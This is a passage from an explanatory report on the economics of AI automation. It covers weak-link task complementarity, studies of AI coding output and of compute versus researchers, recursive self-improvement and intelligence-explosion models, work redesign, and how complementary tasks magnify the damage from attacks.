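| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 4.6 | 464 |

In every column, raising the automated share of tasks from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies output by as much as automating the first 90 per cent did. But the table weakens the claim that large effects require nearly all tasks to be automated. If people can move into the remaining work, automating 90 per cent could multiply output 100 times at an elasticity of 0.5. The size of the effect then depends on the elasticity, how fast AI takes over tasks and how easily people can change jobs.

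Jones and Tonetti simulated how fast this process would unfold in the American economy. They calibrated their model on past automation, which they measured by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year. They call this measurement heroic, and their results are preliminary. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite in about 2060, once the last weak links are gone. Both simulations treat tasks as complements, so weak links alone do not determine how soon growth takes off.

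*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI executives to weak links. Part of the disagreement is about when AI will automate tasks. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post about Jones's work, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, based on the view that AI will automate tasks earlier.

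### From written code to released software

Software offers an early test, because programmers have adopted AI faster than most workers and researchers can count their output at several stages. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, the latest of which can work on a task without supervision.

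| Stage | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5 times |
| Projects | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits thus rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang model each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort, such as reviewing code. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. At that elasticity, the last two rows imply that even an unlimited number of projects would raise releases by only about 60 per cent, unless AI also helped people release them.

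Their model also implies that a tool offering a modest improvement close to the release can increase final output more than one offering a large improvement in writing code, because fewer bottlenecks remain after it.

They found a similar loss between the release of apps and their use. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. Either the extra apps were poor or people take time to find new ones, and the data cannot distinguish these explanations.

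This is the best evidence so far that large gains on one task can shrink before they reach customers, but the elasticity is less certain. It comes from a model that holds human effort at the later stages fixed, although developers who write code faster can spend more time reviewing it. The study also records only whether a developer released something, so a much larger release counts the same as a small one, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

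### Researchers and computing power

The elasticity matters most in AI research, where automated researchers might design better AI systems, which would then do better research. Researchers also need computing power, or *compute*, to test their ideas. If researchers and compute are strong complements, a shortage of compute would soon limit what even millions of automated researchers could do.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they could measure how much the companies responded by using more compute per employee.

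Their first model measures compute directly and gives an elasticity of 2.58. Their second allows for the growing size of AI models, since a company testing ideas on larger models needs more compute for each experiment, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the two-task example, with time fixed, an elasticity of 2.58 would raise output about 35-fold, and an elasticity of zero would not raise it.

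The data are too limited to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of their second equation, so that equation in effect tests only whether companies changed their headcounts when prices changed. They warn that the estimate from that equation in particular could be badly wrong.

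Past data may also be a poor guide. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that compute and software improved together, so some of the apparent gains from better software may come from more compute. It also lists ways around a compute shortage, such as learning more from small experiments and using less compute per experiment.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements. It distinguishes gains in efficiency, which get more AI research out of the same compute, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and people cannot move between tasks, efficiency gains alone cannot raise research output above the ceiling in the earlier table, which is 10 times the starting level when people still do a tenth of the tasks.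 Capability gains that cut people's share to a twentieth double that ceiling.

### Can the feedback sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid choosing an elasticity between compute and researchers. They ask how much each gain in AI capability raises research productivity, whatever the reason. Progress would speed up without more people or compute if the product of three numbers were greater than 1:

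- the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort, which they put at about 1
- the gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is the least certain number
- the gain in index points from better algorithms, about 6.5 for every 2.7-fold improvement

The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. A rough estimate comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is 9 per cent per point over 16 points. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

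Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, which strengthens their conclusion that the feedback did not sustain itself over this period. But an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase in the gain per point, and they expect that gain to be rising. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

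Even a self-sustaining acceleration could stop. If two processes each use half the compute in training a model and AI makes only one of them 100 times more efficient, the total falls by a little under half. This is the same calculation as the row for an elasticity of 0.5, and Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They also think AI is more likely to first speed up work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than the broader abilities most of the economy depends on.

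In a research note, METR (2026) adds that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and that two of the economists who wrote the study cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Reorganising work around AI

Weak-link calculations often keep the tasks fixed and replace people one task at a time. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) let workers use the time that automation saves to do their remaining tasks better. Suppose a worker has 12 hours for three tasks, each task's quality equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the qualities. With four hours on each task, output is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Now suppose a machine does one task at a quality of 2.5, below the worker's 4. The worker can then spend six hours on each of the other two tasks, so output rises to 2.5 × 6 × 6 = 90. If the machine did two tasks at that quality, output would fall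 to 2.5 × 2.5 × 12 = 75.

The value of automating one task therefore depends on which others the machine already does. Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, since the remaining tasks become more valuable. They conclude that indexes that add up each task's exposure to AI overstate how many workers AI will displace, because these weighted sums treat every task separately and so leave out this effect.

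Firms can also give AI several neighbouring steps together, a sequence that Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) call a chain in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. Suppose a person has to check the work whenever AI hands it over. If AI does steps one, two, four and five of a job, the person has to check twice. If AI also does step three, the person checks only once, which could be cheaper even though a person does that step better. In the paper's data, AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring ones. Some apparent bottlenecks may therefore disappear when firms redesign the process, though a step with serious consequences may still need a person.

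The elasticity may also rise over time. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which AI makes it easier to replace labour with capital, which typically speeds up growth. In the two-task example, output doubles if the elasticity is 0.5 and increases 30-fold if it is 2. Jones and Tonetti's model partly allows for this. Tasks remain complements, but firms can replace workers with machines within each task, so the elasticity between capital and labour changes as automation spreads. An estimate from past data, such as the 0.4 to 0.5 they cite from Alwyn Young, may therefore be too low for an economy in which machines can do most tasks.

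Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as automation advanced fast enough, but Jones and Tonetti doubt that it will advance that fast.

### Complementary tasks and sabotage

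Complementarity between tasks slows the economic benefits of AI, but it also increases the damage from an attack. AI has to help with most of an economy's tasks to make it much richer, while an attacker only has to disable one task that the others depend on. When one of two tasks falls to a hundredth of its normal output, total output falls by 98 per cent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, by 90 per cent with an elasticity of 1, and by about half if the tasks are perfect substitutes.

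Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes this point about his own theory with the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The attacker still has to complete every step of the attack, but the attack doesn't depend on progress in construction, nursing or law.

The damage from an attack depends on how quickly people can find a substitute for what it broke. If a company's payment system has no backup, that system is a weak link for as long as it is down. A company that can switch to another system within an hour loses much less. Backups and spare capacity in effect raise the elasticity of substitution, so they can reduce the harm even if they don't stop the attack.
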